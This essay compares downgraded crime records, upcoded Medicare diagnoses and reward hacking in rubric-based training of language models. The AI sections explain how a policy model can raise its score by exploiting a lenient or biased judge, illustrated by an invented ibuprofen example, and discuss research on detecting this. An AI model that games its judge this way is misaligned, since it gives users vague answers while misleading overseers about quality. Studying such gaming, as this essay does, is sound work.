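# Ambiguous rubrics and exploitable language-model judges compared with the gaming of crime and diagnosis categories

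## Classification gaming, written rubrics and language-model judges

Classification gaming means improving a measured result by changing how cases are categorised without changing the cases themselves. Police forces under pressure to show less crime have done it by downgrading, or recording offences as less serious than the facts support. Hospitals and insurers that earn more for sicker patients have done it by upcoding, or recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than the patient's record supports. Developers of language models have met a related problem when training one model on the scores that another model gives its answers. Those scores can rise because the criteria are vague or the scoring model has weaknesses, even when the answers get no better.

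Suppose someone steals a two-year-old bicycle in New York. The owner paid $1,400 for it, and similar used bicycles sell for $900 to $1,100. Under *Grand Larceny in the fourth degree* (2014), published by the New York State Senate, the theft is a felony if the property is worth more than $1,000. A neighbouring section from the same source, *Larceny; value of stolen property*, defines value as the market value at the time and place of the crime, or the replacement cost if the market value can't be satisfactorily ascertained. If neither standard yields a figure, the law deems the value to be less than $250. An officer could therefore record the same theft as a felony by valuing the bicycle at $1,050, or as a lesser theft by valuing it at $950. If the officer finds no reliable resale price and uses replacement cost, the theft is probably a felony, but if the officer reports that no value could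 be established, it falls far below the felony threshold.

This choice affects only some statistics. Nolan, Haas and colleagues (2006), in *Establishing the “Statistical Accuracy” of Uniform Crime Reports (UCR) in West Virginia*, point out that a wrong dollar value doesn't change the larceny total in the FBI's national statistics, because that total includes thefts of any value. The valuation matters in counts that separate felony thefts from other thefts.

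An officer has little reason to value the bicycle at $950 rather than $1,050 until his commander's standing depends on the felony count. The American methodologist Donald Campbell (1979) stated the general rule, now known as Campbell's law, in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, a paper first issued in 1976. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Allinson's 2012 review of *The Crime Numbers Game*). The law covers damage to both the indicator and the work it measures. If detectives take up only felonies, a low valuation distorts the statistics and also means that nobody looks for the bicycle. In the same decade, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed a similar rule for money-supply targets, that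 a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's version arguably came first.

A commander can also lower the felony count by sending patrols to the bicycle racks. This changes the events themselves, which was the purpose of the target. Real changes are not always welcome, though. A Soviet cartoon of the 1950s, perhaps apocryphal, showed a nail factory that met its annual target, set in tons, by making a single enormous nail. The factory gamed its target by changing its actual output. Hood and Piotrowska recall the cartoon in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, then discuss creative categorization, which is closer to the bicycle example and means placing units of spending in whichever category suits the player. NATO's guideline is that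 members should spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and Britain's reported spending for 2015 newly included provision for war pensions, which did not strengthen its defences. Hood and Piotrowska expect the true and reported values of a category to coincide where nobody gains by misreporting, and to diverge where somebody does. They can diverge because people write categories in ordinary language, whose boundaries a motivated reader can blur.

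Hood and Piotrowska use "gaming" only for conduct that stops short of fabrication. By their definition, an officer who picks $950 from an honest range of $900 to $1,100 games the count, while an officer who writes $950 for a bicycle with a market price of $1,400 falsifies it. Strictly speaking, only the second officer is downgrading, because the first officer's range supports either category. Either choice lowers the felony count by one, and classification gaming covers both.

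Honest error is harder to distinguish from either. Nolan and colleagues define a classification error as one in which police record the facts of an incident correctly but assign the wrong type of crime. The causes they list include misread definitions, deliberate downgrading and faulty software. For example, "simple assault" may be the right label for the prosecutor when an assault with a weapon causes no serious injury, but the national statistics count the incident as aggravated assault because of the weapon. From a sample of records in West Virginia, Nolan and colleagues estimated that only 4.17 per cent of 31,084 reports were in the wrong category, but that the violent crime total was too low by 22.49 per cent. A disproportionate share of the error was between aggravated and simple assault. Deliberate downgrading would produce this skew, but it would also arise if a force's officers had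 all learned the prosecutor's definition, and we cannot tell from the totals alone which happened.

Honest errors can distort crime counts even when officers err at the same rate in both directions. Nolan and colleagues imagine a department with 5,000 recorded larcenies and 500 recorded burglaries, where 5 per cent of each belong in the other category. Correcting the records moves 25 cases out of burglary and 250 in, so the true number of burglaries is 725.

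### Training by reward

Developers face the same gap between a measure and the thing measured when they train a language model with rewards. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check the final result or run tests on the code. No such check exists for advice to a patient, so developers use a second language model, called the judge (or verifier or grader in some papers), to score it.

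The judge could simply give each answer an overall mark. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a more structured method, in which every prompt comes with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Positive weights belong to things the answer should do and negative weights to faults. The judge decides, yes or no, whether each criterion holds, and a formula turns the decisions into a reward:

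$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns a positive weight by meeting the criterion. A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer earns the weight's absolute value by avoiding that fault. Dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

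Take an invented case. A woman on blood-pressure tablets asks whether she may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The policy's answer tells her to ask her pharmacist first, adds that painkillers can affect the body in various ways, and stops there. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Points from a strict judge | Points from a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to consult a doctor or pharmacist first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
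| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names paracetamol as a possible alternative | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her to stop her blood-pressure tablets | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The strict judge finds only the first criterion met and the fault avoided. The lenient judge also accepts the remark about painkillers as an explanation of the risk to her blood pressure. The reward jumps by a third, and the woman knows no more than she did. If the judge makes this allowance regularly, a vague remark pays exactly as well as the explanation, and training does nothing to favour the explanation. (The formula has another consequence that is easy to overlook: a blank reply avoids the fault too, and so earns 4/14, or 0.29.)

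The reward in training is therefore a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality the developers want. Reward hacking means that the proxy rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls. The term does not imply that the policy intends this, since training reinforces whatever wording scores well.

### What a judge's score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score $J$ as a sum:

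$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

The term $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, or how well it does the task. $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, which are systematic preferences for features outside the intended quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, the unsystematic variation in the judge's marks. The lenient judge's three extra points could be bias or noise. They are noise if the judge made a one-off error, since over thousands of answers such errors favour no particular way of writing. If the judge accepts any remark on the right topic, the points are bias, and training can exploit it. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training without a rise in the average of $r_{\text{true}}$.

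Nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$, so Wang and colleagues work around this experimentally by adding a known bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, to an ordinary judge's score. They treat the score without the bonus as the reference for quality, though it is only an approximation because the ordinary judge has its own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues instead have a panel of three stronger judges, from different model families and not used in training, mark the same answers again. The panel members agree with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues still don't treat the panel as ground truth, and rightly, since different models may miss the same problems.

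The equation also has no separate term for a fault in the rubric. The ibuprofen rubric contains no criterion against false statements, so an answer could meet every criterion, invent a dangerous dose and still receive full marks from a judge that applied the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish such gaps from the judge's errors because a better judge would not close them.

### The parallel, and where gaming gets in

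Set side by side, the arrangements correspond as follows.

| | Crime records | Diagnosis payments | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Reported incident | Patient's condition | Answer |
| Category | Offence definition | Diagnosis code | Rubric criterion |
| Who applies it | Recording officer | Medical coder | Judge |
| What depends on the result | Meeting a crime target | Payment | Reward |
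| Later check | Audit of crime reports | Audit of medical records | Reference panel |

The row on who applies the category hides an important difference. An officer or coder often classifies the case himself, so the same person has both the motive and the discretion (the room a rule leaves for choosing between categories). In model training, the judge decides whether a criterion is met but gains nothing by being lenient. The reward goes to the policy, which cannot enter the yes or no itself and has to write something that leads the judge to enter it. This also makes the definition of classification gaming harder to apply. The bicycle stays the same whatever the officer writes down, whereas a policy that exploits its judge changes the text without making it more valuable to the reader. A closer police equivalent would be a sergeant who words his report so that a clerk in another office files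 the theft as a minor one.

In both settings, gaming requires a person or system able to exploit the categories. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) expect the extent of gaming to depend on a mixture of motive and opportunity. Opportunity can come from loose wording, a fallible classifier or missing review. These sources are worth distinguishing because fixing one may do nothing about the others.

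Wording is loose when a competent and honest reader could place the same case on either side. "Market value", for example, is loose for a used bicycle without a settled price. Had the ibuprofen rubric asked only that the answer "mention the risks of painkillers", even a flawless judge might have had to credit the vague remark. More specific wording is the obvious fix, but it has a drawback. Hood and Piotrowska call new spending categories a "two-edged sword" because each one adds a boundary that somebody can blur.

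A fallible classifier gets a case wrong even though the wording is clear enough. In the worked example, the criterion already required an explanation about blood pressure, but the lenient judge credited the answer anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues find cases where judges accept an answer that meets only half of a two-part requirement, credit a claim the answer never made, or accept an answer because it is on the right general topic. Redrafting the criterion may help such a judge, but only if ambiguity misled it.

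A wrong classification can stand when nobody reviews it. Bevan and Hood describe a central authority that sees only a report that an organisation has met its targets. All may be well, or the organisation may have let its unmeasured work decline. It may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, as some English surgeries did when they were told to see patients within 48 hours and refused to book appointments any further ahead. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact by fabricating data or exploiting an ambiguous definition. The authority cannot tell these cases apart without other evidence. A developer who watches only the proxy reward has the same problem, because the reward rises whether the policy has learned to explain the risk of ibuprofen or only to mention it.

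## Downgraded crimes and attempts to limit recording discretion, 1974 to 2026

Police make several decisions about a reported crime before counting it, and any of them can make the crime look less serious or remove it from the total. Suppose a man comes home to find his door forced and his television gone. The officer who answers his call may discourage him from making a report. If the officer does take a report, he may leave out the forced door, and he puts a value on the television. He or a supervisor then classifies the crime, perhaps as burglary or perhaps as the lesser offences of unlawful entry and theft. Weeks later, a detective may remove the complaint from the count by declaring it unfounded, meaning that no crime took place. Downgrading happens at the valuation and the choice of offence, so an auditor who checks only those two steps will miss crimes that officers never wrote up.

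### Evidence from American cities

Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, examined Washington, D.C.'s crime statistics up to June 1971, when the Nixon administration was pressing for a substantial reduction in crime. The FBI's index of serious crime then included a larceny only if the property was worth $50 or more. Seidman and Couzens found that the share of larcenies valued at $50 or more dropped after a new police chief began holding commanders responsible for their figures. They attributed at least part of the city's fall in serious crime to lower valuations of stolen property. Rising prices should have pushed more thefts over $50 each year, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. Campbell cited the study in the paper that set out his law.

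The FBI later dropped the $50 threshold from its index. This ended the reward for undervaluing stolen property in the national figures without requiring the FBI to define "value" more precisely. It also made the index less informative, because thefts now count equally whatever the property is worth.

In the 1990s, the New York police department gave its commanders a new reason to care about their figures by introducing Compstat, a system of regular meetings at which senior officers question precinct commanders about recent crime. John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers about Compstat's effect on the statistics. Allinson reviewed their book, *The Crime Numbers Game*. Their first survey, in 2008, went to retired captains and higher ranks, and 491 of them replied, about two in five. Those who had served under Compstat remembered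 more pressure to reduce serious crime, and weaker demands for accurate figures, than those who had retired before it. A second survey, in 2012, covered all ranks and drew 1,962 replies from 4,069 invitations. About half of the respondents who had retired since 2002 said they knew personally of manipulated reports.

These answers show that many officers had encountered manipulation, but not how many reports it affected. An officer who saw one altered report in twenty years counts the same as an officer who saw hundreds. Officers with a grievance may also have been more willing to reply. Because the replies were anonymous, nobody could trace the incidents and check them.

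In its defence, the department cited *Managing Crime Counts* (2006), in which Dennis Smith and Robert Purtell of New York University had judged its data reliable, drawing in part on the department's own audits. Their conclusion and the retirees' accounts can both be true. Auditors who reread completed reports cannot find a victim whom an officer turned away, and a low overall error rate can hide a large error in one category, as Nolan and colleagues found in West Virginia. In 2013 David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, former federal prosecutors whom the police commissioner had asked to review the audits, similarly reported that few New York reports were wrong but that the errors tended to be downgrades. They thought these errors might have an appreciable effect on some crime rates.

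Corey Rayburn Yung (2014), in *How to Lie with Rape Statistics*, looked for manipulated rape counts without access to any reports. Journalists in Baltimore, New Orleans, Philadelphia and St. Louis had found police removing rape complaints from the count by declaring them unfounded after little or no investigation, classifying them as lesser offences or never writing them down. Yung reasoned that such practices would leave unusual patterns in a department's statistics, so he tested for outliers among 210 departments that each served at least 100,000 people. About 22 per cent had irregularities that suggested considerable undercounting between 1995 and 2012.

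A department cannot pass this test simply by keeping tidy files. But an outlier may have an innocent cause that the statistics don't reveal, and the test depends on most departments being roughly honest. If nearly all of them wrote off rape complaints at the same rate, none would stand out. The test also cannot separate the three practices, so it doesn't show how many complaints police wrongly declared unfounded.

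### A national rule in England and Wales

England and Wales tried to limit police discretion over whether to record a crime at all. Until 2002 some forces recorded a crime when a victim reported one, while others first looked for evidence that it had happened. In April that year, forces across the two countries adopted a single test, the National Crime Recording Standard. The police must record a crime if, on the balance of probability, the circumstances as reported amount to an offence in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. Someone who reports a stolen television, for example, doesn't have to prove that they owned one. To cancel the record later, the force needs further information showing that no crime occurred.

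Recorded crime rose, as it should under such a rule. In *National Crime Recording Standard*, an analysis for the Home Office, Simmons, Legg and Hosking (2003) estimated that the change added about 10 per cent to total recorded crime in the first year, and more than twice as much to violence against the person. The police recorded 7 per cent more crime than in the year before, but would have recorded about 3 per cent less without the new standard. Anyone who judged forces by the raw total would have concluded that crime was rising, because the police had begun to count it more honestly.

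The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked forces' compliance in the years after the standard was introduced, so the early improvement reflects both the standard and the audits. The audits stopped in 2007 while the standard stayed in force, which helps somewhat to separate their effects. In *Analysis of Variation in Crime Trends*, the Office for National Statistics (2013) compared police figures with a household survey of people's experience of crime. Between 2006/07 and 2011/12, comparable crime fell by 17 per cent in the survey and by 33 per cent in police records. The Office suspected that compliance with the standard had slipped.

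For *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), the police inspectorate traced what forces in England and Wales had done with people's reports. It estimated that forces were failing to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rape. They heard about pressure from targets, but many of the failures came from weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, so a missing crime is not proof of gaming.

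After 2014 the inspectorate checked crime recording regularly, and its estimate of accuracy rose from about 80 per cent to about 92 per cent in figures the Office for Statistics Regulation cited in 2024, although the basic test for recording a crime had not changed. These figures can't isolate the effect of inspection, because every force was inspected and budgets, targets and public attention changed over the same years. Still, recording appears to have deteriorated when outside checks lapsed and improved when they returned, under much the same rule. The first-year jump shows that clearer wording can matter a good deal, but its effect doesn't seem to last without outside checks.

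### Washington, D.C., in 2025 and 2026

More than fifty years after the larceny study, Washington's police again faced accusations that pressure from superiors was lowering the recorded crime rate. The department publishes a daily report covering nine categories of offence. In 2025 it suspended a district commander accused of changing crime statistics. President Trump cited alleged manipulation when he took temporary control of the department that August. Congressional staff then interviewed the suspended commander and the seven district commanders still serving.

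In *Leadership Breakdown*, published on 14 December 2025, the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of prioritizing lower published crime figures over reducing crime. Commanders had to account for their districts in front of colleagues twice a week in person and three times by video. Several said they were humiliated or feared being transferred when crime rose. One said executives had also begun to insist on discussing offences that would affect the published figures before anyone classified them.

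In the interviews, two commanders described ways of moving a case out of a public category. One had reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, an offence in the daily report. After a call to an executive assistant chief, the commander was told that it was endangerment with a firearm, which the daily report omits. The other noticed on taking over a district that officers were recording burglary calls as unlawful entry and theft. The officers' accounts would describe somebody who came home to an open door and a missing television. The commander conceded that the lesser labels "technically" fitted but thought burglary was the proper charge.

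Five days later the committee's Democratic staff published a rebuttal based on the same interviews. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) quotes commanders who denied feeling pressure to downgrade crimes and who considered the daily report accurate. It also makes a credible argument that commanders have a reason to record crime fully, because they use the figures to decide where to send officers. The commander who had noticed the burglaries testified that hiding crime would deprive the district of resources. Commanders may thus have reasons both to record crime and to hide it, and which is stronger presumably depends on how much a bad briefing can hurt them. The Republican staff had kept the full transcripts private, so outside readers could not judge either side's choice of quotations.

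The dispute was sharpest over offences that the D.C. Council had created to fill the gap between serious and minor ones, such as endangerment with a firearm, which covers reckless shooting that hits nobody. These categories let officers describe a case more exactly, but they also create the kind of boundary that Hood and Piotrowska warned about. The public assault count falls if officers use the new offence for shootings they would once have recorded as assaults with a dangerous weapon. If they use it instead of unlawful discharge, a lesser offence, the count stays the same and the shooting is recorded as more serious than before. The House Oversight Committee quoted a commander who called the department's use of the category inappropriate. Its Democratic members' staff quoted another commander, who believed that most of the cases would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharges.

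Settling this required reading individual reports, which federal prosecutors had been doing since August. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the district, said her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She said a significant number of the reports were misclassified in a way that made crime look lower, but that the conduct was not a crime. In a draft, her office mainly blamed a "culture of coercive fear" around Smith, according to FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*. Witnesses had also told prosecutors about deliberate downgrading in the years before Smith became chief.

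The draft, though, lent little support to the Republican case on the disputed gun offence. The House Oversight Committee Democrats report that prosecutors identified only six wrongly classified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been assault with a dangerous weapon. Ten cases that officers had recorded as aggravated assault should have been. We can't turn these counts into error rates without knowing how many reports of each kind the prosecutors read, but they do suggest that the new endangerment category was not the main way crimes dropped out of the public figures.

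The police department's own investigators found far more downgraded reports among thefts. Their inquiry, which ended in the spring of 2026, linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, according to The Washington Times's (2026) account of the unreleased 554-page report. They said that one captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence that the daily report leaves out. He admitted labelling crimes as less severe than they were and blamed pressure and mistreatment by senior officers at the briefings. The suspended commander had reclassified 157 offences, but he told investigators he did so to make the records accurate.

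His defence shows why a count of reclassifications cannot by itself measure downgrading. Commanders told the congressional staff that video, new witnesses or a changed story often changes which offence is correct after the first report. A count of 157 edits could therefore reflect corrections or new errors, and only comparing each edit with the facts of the case can show which. The captain's admission is stronger evidence because it concerns what he knew when he made the changes.

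In May 2026 the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, placed 13 officers on leave, all facing possible dismissal. By late July two had left the department and 11 remained on leave, the Associated Press reported. The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Smith, who had announced her resignation in December, has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. Her denial is compatible with the captain's account, since an officer who fears the next briefing may downgrade thefts without being told to.

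Crime in Washington did fall, despite the scandal. Homicides are hard to conceal, and they have dropped every year since a peak in 2023. Several commanders also told the committee that, in their own experience, crime had declined. Democratic staff cited FBI data showing the same trend, as well as emergency-room admissions, which are a stronger check because the FBI data come from the same police reports. The size of the fall is uncertain for offences that police could easily record as lesser ones. The Washington Times reported that police data in mid-May 2026 showed killings down 36 per cent for the year and assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37 per cent. More accurate recording could explain this difference, and so could a real increase in assaults.

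### Checking the offence against the narrative

Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the city's inspector general to examine the allegations, and his office chose to inspect the controls that should have caught any misclassification. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) reported on 28 July that these controls had broken down for a prolonged period between 2015 and 2025. Inspectors conducted 30 interviews, rode with patrol officers and read a sample of reports. They did not try to determine whether particular incidents or the published statistics were accurate. They reported no finding of intent, but some interviewees described supervisors who influenced classifications to match the crime trends they wanted.

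The Dallas city auditor planned to examine whether controls ensured accurate crime statistics. One council member wanted the audit to establish whether police were downgrading crimes, according to FOX 4's *Dallas investigating potential inaccuracies in crime reports*. A police major said that some aggravated robberies had been downgraded but that the problem was not extensive. An audit of controls could find that safeguards were missing without testing whether downgrading was extensive.

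Washington's police department had closed its most important safeguard, the Staff Review Unit, around 2013. The unit's examiners read the narrative in an incident report, the officer's written account of what happened, and checked that it supported the chosen offence. If it didn't, they could return the report for correction. The unit's coordinator had the final say when an officer, a sergeant and the unit disagreed. The examiners were civilians and officers on limited duty who worked outside the patrol chain of command, so they did not answer to the commanders whose figures they could change.

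After the unit closed, checking classifications fell to district commanders and their supervisors, who had less time for the work and a stake in the result. Written instructions from 2003 and 2012 still assigned duties to the closed unit. The opportunity for misclassification had therefore grown about ten years before Smith took charge. If the commanders' complaints about her briefings are accurate, the motive grew stronger later. This order would help explain why prosecutors heard about both old habits of downgrading and a recent increase in pressure.

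Changes to an approved report were also easy to miss. The department's records software let authorised users change the offence without a second approval and without notifying the reporting officer or the officer's supervisor. Staff had legitimate reasons for such edits, such as meeting federal reporting requirements. The software logged the edits, but no unit was responsible for routinely reviewing the logs. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, the department also had no document matching permissions to duties, so staff had little way to tell whether someone had more access than the job required.

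Restoring independent review would address both problems, provided that the narratives are good enough to review. Inspectors examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025, and 66 of them had blank or inadequate narratives or lacked other required information. Because the sample contained only rejected reports, it does not show how common the fault was overall. The software had let all 66 through to a supervisor without a warning, and supervisors returned 13 of the 107 without explaining what was wrong. An examiner who compares an offence with a narrative depends on what the officer chose to write, so if the officer leaves out a forced door, a burglary can look correctly recorded as theft.

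The department agreed with all five of the inspectors' recommendations. Its new Data Quality and Compliance Branch was to begin checking reports in the second half of August 2026 and to be fully operational by the new year. The only step Carroll declined was having the branch compare emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. He argued that call operators don't know the criminal code and that the labels they choose after a short conversation will often differ from what an officer concludes at the scene.

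The inspectors answered that they would not treat such a difference as an error. They wanted the comparison because it could reveal calls that had never become crime reports. In August 2025, a police supervisor ordered three calls filed under a single complaint number, believing they were about one event. An emergency dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries near one another, so staff recorded all three. If the dispatcher had not asked, an examiner reading the finished report could have found one correctly classified burglary.

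## Upcoded diagnoses and the redesign of payment categories, 1983 to 2026

In 1983 Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, began paying hospitals a fixed price for each stay. It had previously reimbursed them for what each patient cost. The price depended on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category based mainly on the diagnoses in the record and any surgery. A hospital that treated the patient for less kept the difference. It also earned more if its coders could place the same patient in a group with a higher price. This incentive was more direct than a police commander's incentive to record a crime as less serious, because the hospital could look up what each diagnosis was worth.

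A hypothetical hospital receives $7,000 multiplied by a weight for the patient's group. Pneumonia has a weight of 0.7, or 1.0 if the patient also has a complication from an official list. The hospital receives $4,900 for an elderly man with pneumonia, or $7,000 if his doctor also records heart failure, which is on the list. He may well have heart failure, in which case the hospital deserves the larger sum for a harder case. But payment depends on the recorded diagnoses, so the hospital receives the same $7,000 if the doctor has exaggerated a mild symptom into a disease.

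David Hsia and colleagues (1988), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Coding for Medicare Patients under the Prospective-Payment System*, had the diagnoses recoded in a sample of 7,050 records from 239 hospitals, for stays in late 1984 and early 1985. The new codes put 20.8 per cent of the patients in a different payment group. Of these errors, 61.7 per cent favoured the hospital, whereas honest mistakes should favour the hospital and Medicare about equally often. As with the assault records in West Virginia, the skew suggests a motive but can't show which errors were deliberate.

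In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Leemore Dafny (2005) tested whether hospitals upcoded for higher payments. Many diagnosis groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients who had a complication or were at least 70. In 1988 Medicare's administrators dropped the age test. Patients aged 70 or over without complications moved to the lower-priced group, so the patients left in the upper group were sicker on average and its price rose. The reform caused large price changes for 43 per cent of Medicare admissions, and the price gap widened much more in some pairs than in others. Hospitals responded mainly by recording more patients in the groups whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did this most.

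Some of the increase was presumably honest, since hospitals had not previously needed to record a complication to get the higher price for a patient of 75. More complete recording would explain a general rise in complications, but not why the rise was larger where the price gap was larger. Dafny also found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or gave them more intensive care, which makes this close to a pure case of classification gaming.

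### The severity split of 2008

In October 2007, at the start of its 2008 financial year, Medicare made its next big reform, replacing 538 payment groups with 745 finer ones. Many of the new groups divided one illness into three levels: no listed complication, a complication, or a major complication. The finer groups were meant to pay hospitals more fairly, because a hospital that picked out the healthier patients within a group had earned as much per stay as one that took the sickest. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also tightened its list of complications. About 78 per cent of patients had at least one complication under the old list, and about 40 per cent under the new one.

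After the tightening, for example, "congestive heart failure" with no further detail no longer counted as a complication. "Chronic systolic heart failure" counted as a complication, and "acute systolic heart failure" as a major one. If the invented hospital's weight for pneumonia with a major complication is 1.4, the hospital would now receive $4,900, $7,000 or $9,800 for the same man, depending on which of these phrases his doctor uses.

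CMS's actuaries predicted that hospitals would document and code more fully under the new payment groups, raising payments by 4.8 per cent without any change in how sick patients were. CMS planned to cut prices in advance to cancel the increase, but Congress halved the planned cuts for the first two years. CMS then measured the effect by running the same bills through both the old groups and the new ones. Sicker patients should have raised the average weight under both sets of groups, while wording that mattered only to the new groups should have raised only the new average. On this basis CMS attributed an increase of 2.5 per cent to documentation and coding in 2008, and 5.4 per cent by 2009. Hospitals objected that the method counted some real growth in severity as coding. In January 2013 Congress told CMS to recover $11 billion.

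The finer categories therefore gave hospitals new ways to raise their payments by changing only the record. Not all of this was necessarily upcoding. A doctor who replaces "heart failure" with an accurate description of the type has improved the record, and CMS said at the time that it saw nothing wrong with hospitals using every coding opportunity that the record supported. The 5.4 per cent is an estimate of how much more recorded severity rose than real severity, and it includes honest descriptions that hospitals previously had no reason to write.

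Later evidence gives more reason to suspect upcoding. In *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19 and Warrants Further Scrutiny* (2021), the federal health department's inspector general found that stays billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20 per cent between 2014 and 2019, while stays at the other levels fell. Patients at the highest level also went home sooner on average than before, which is odd if they were as ill as their records implied. More than half of these stays reached the highest level because of a single diagnosis, and a more detailed scale gives little protection against upcoding when one diagnosis can move a patient up a level. The inspectors had not read the patients' records, so they called for closer scrutiny rather than alleging fraud.

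### Risk scores and the search for diagnoses

More than half of eligible Medicare members now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed yearly sum for each member and arrange the member's care. CMS adjusts the sum by a risk score, which combines facts such as age and sex with the diagnoses the insurer submitted for the previous year. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His insurer received $6,726 a year for his age and sex, plus $1,284 for diabetes without complications. A diagnosis of vascular disease would have added another $3,620, regardless of how much the insurer spent treating it.

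Even truthful coding can push these payments above cost. CMS calculates the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare, where doctors mostly earn fees for procedures and have little reason to list every illness. For example, 100 people in traditional Medicare might cost $6,000 each a year, except for ten with vascular disease who cost $10,000 each, for a total of $640,000. If doctors record the disease in only five of the ten, the other five raise the average cost of people without a recorded diagnosis to about $6,210, and the disease appears to add about $3,790. An insurer that correctly records all ten cases among 100 identical members would receive about $659,000, which is 3 per cent more than the members would cost in traditional Medicare.

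Insurers have two main tools for finding diagnoses that doctors did not report. In a health risk assessment, a clinician questions and examines a member, either at an annual check-up or on a home visit that the insurer arranges. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or contractors reread the medical record and add diagnoses missing from the doctor's report. Both have legitimate uses. An assessment can reveal a gap in a member's care, and a chart review can catch a real condition that the doctor left off the form.

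A chart review resembles the check that Washington's police department gave up when it closed its review unit, except that these reviewers work for the insurer, which profits when they add diagnoses. *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, by Patil and Graham, cites the inspector general's 2019 finding that insurers almost always used chart reviews to add diagnoses rather than delete them. To estimate how much such diagnoses were worth, MedPAC looked for conditions that appeared only on a chart review or an assessment, with no other record of a hospital or doctor treating them that year. For 2022, it found 9.0 million that came only from chart reviews and 5.7 million only from assessments. Together the two tools accounted for about $34 billion in payments in 2023 and about half of all coding intensity.

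Insurers can also influence doctors directly, by paying them for each diagnosis they confirm, giving them a share of the premium or buying their practices. MedPAC cites a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices. These doctors' Medicare Advantage patients had risk scores that were 25 per cent higher after two years and 35 per cent higher after five. The patients did not use more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. An untreated condition may still be real, but patients who had become that much sicker would probably have needed more drugs or appointments.

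Competition puts a Medicare Advantage insurer at a disadvantage if it codes less aggressively than its rivals. Insurers submit bids, and a low bid earns them a rebate to spend mainly on extras such as dental care, which attract members. MedPAC constructed an example in which three plans cover identical people at identical cost. A plan with a risk score of 0.97 earns a monthly rebate of $15 per member, while a plan that has raised its score to 1.03 through coding earns $52. The third plan has a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating, and it earns $49, so coding raises the rebate more than the top quality rating does.

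### Removing the payoff

Since 2010 CMS has dealt with coding differences partly by cutting every Medicare Advantage risk score by the same percentage, which has been 5.9 per cent since 2018. The cut saves money but does little to discourage upcoding, because an insurer that adds a diagnosis still keeps about 94 per cent of its value. It also lowers the scores of insurers that code no more intensively than traditional Medicare. In 2024 about half of the organisations that MedPAC examined, covering 16 per cent of members, coded so lightly that the cut left them worse off. Eight others had coding intensity more than 20 per cent above that of traditional Medicare.

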